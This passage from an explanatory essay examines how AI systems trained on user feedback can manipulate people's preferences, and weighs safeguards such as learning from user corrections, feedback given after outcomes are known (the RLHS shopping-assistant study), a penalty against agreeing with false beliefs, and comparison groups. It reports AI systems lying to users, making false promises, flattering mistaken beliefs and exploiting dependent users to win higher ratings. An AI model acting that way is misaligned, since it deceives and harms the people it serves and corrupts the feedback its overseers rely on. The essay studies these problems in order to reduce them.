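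A system that follows the initial standard can still act against a person's later preferences, although the standard looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Parfit, in which a man called Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he comes to dislike it. The reflective standard has the same weakness if we choose Derek's ambition as the right preference.

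The unanimous standard allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This would allow a tutor whose lessons the pupil approves of both before and after taking them. It rules out the outrage feed, because the reader would object to it before being changed by it.

The unanimous standard can also rule out good influence. Suppose the system recommends difficult novels instead of the outrage feed, and the ratings stay the same. The reader dislikes the first novel but comes to love them, which most of us would call education. Now the real-time and final standards seem right, and the unanimous one seems to hold the reader back. Because the ratings are identical in both cases, a rule based only on ratings can't distinguish them, so the designer has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously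 optimistic about this, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Weakening the incentive

A designer can still make manipulation less rewarding, for example by having the system learn from objects that users supply instead of from their approval of its output. Coactive learning works this way. Because an accepted result causes no update, it would not reinforce lying by the booking assistant. It would not discourage lying either, because users can't correct an error they don't see. The protection also disappears if the developer rewards the system for needing fewer corrections, since talking users out of correcting it then counts as success. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether corrections are accurate, and Williams and colleagues tested only approval, so neither study shows how well this safeguard resists manipulation.

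A second way is to ask for feedback after people know the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see the products' features. One version learned from ratings customers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after a simulation had shown them whether the product met their requirement. What the assistant said didn't affect the simulated outcome, so a false promise couldn't improve it.

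The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. They scored the actual benefit of each purchase on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 meant it didn't meet the requirement and 1 meant it was the cheapest one that did.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
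| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is the strongest evidence for any of these safeguards. But the researchers assigned the requirements, so nobody's taste could change, and the outcome was a matter of fact. Waiting for feedback wouldn't help the news reader, who would rate the outrage feed 9 on the tenth day. Delayed feedback corrects mistaken predictions, but it reflects whatever preferences people have by then.

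A third option limits how far user signals can move the system. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model agree with false beliefs more often than before. Write k for how strongly training favours high rewards, and m₁ and m₀ for the averages of exp(k · reward) over agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty is

(1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and m₁ is twice m₀. Without the penalty, training raises agreement to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 46%. With it, agreement stays at 30%.

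Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar score reduced flattery when a system picked the best of several answers. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Giving user signals a small weight is easier but less dependable. Even at a weight of 0.1, training on Love reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often.

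The remaining safeguard is to compare users with people the system hasn't influenced. A company could randomly assign some new users to a fixed version that doesn't learn from feedback, then ask both groups to judge the same set of answers after a few months. If the groups' judgments differ, the learning system has probably changed what people like. Carroll and colleagues analyse this kind of baseline only in theory. In practice, the fixed version, other apps and friends would still influence the comparison group, and a difference wouldn't show which group's taste is better.

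The comparison also needs many people. If about half of the comparison group prefers a certain kind of answer, the company needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. If the system changes the minds of only 2% of users, the share who prefer that kind of answer moves by at most two points, and each group needs about 9,800 people. The company should therefore look separately at people who rely heavily on the chatbot, since dependence was one of the traits that distinguished the users whom Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit.
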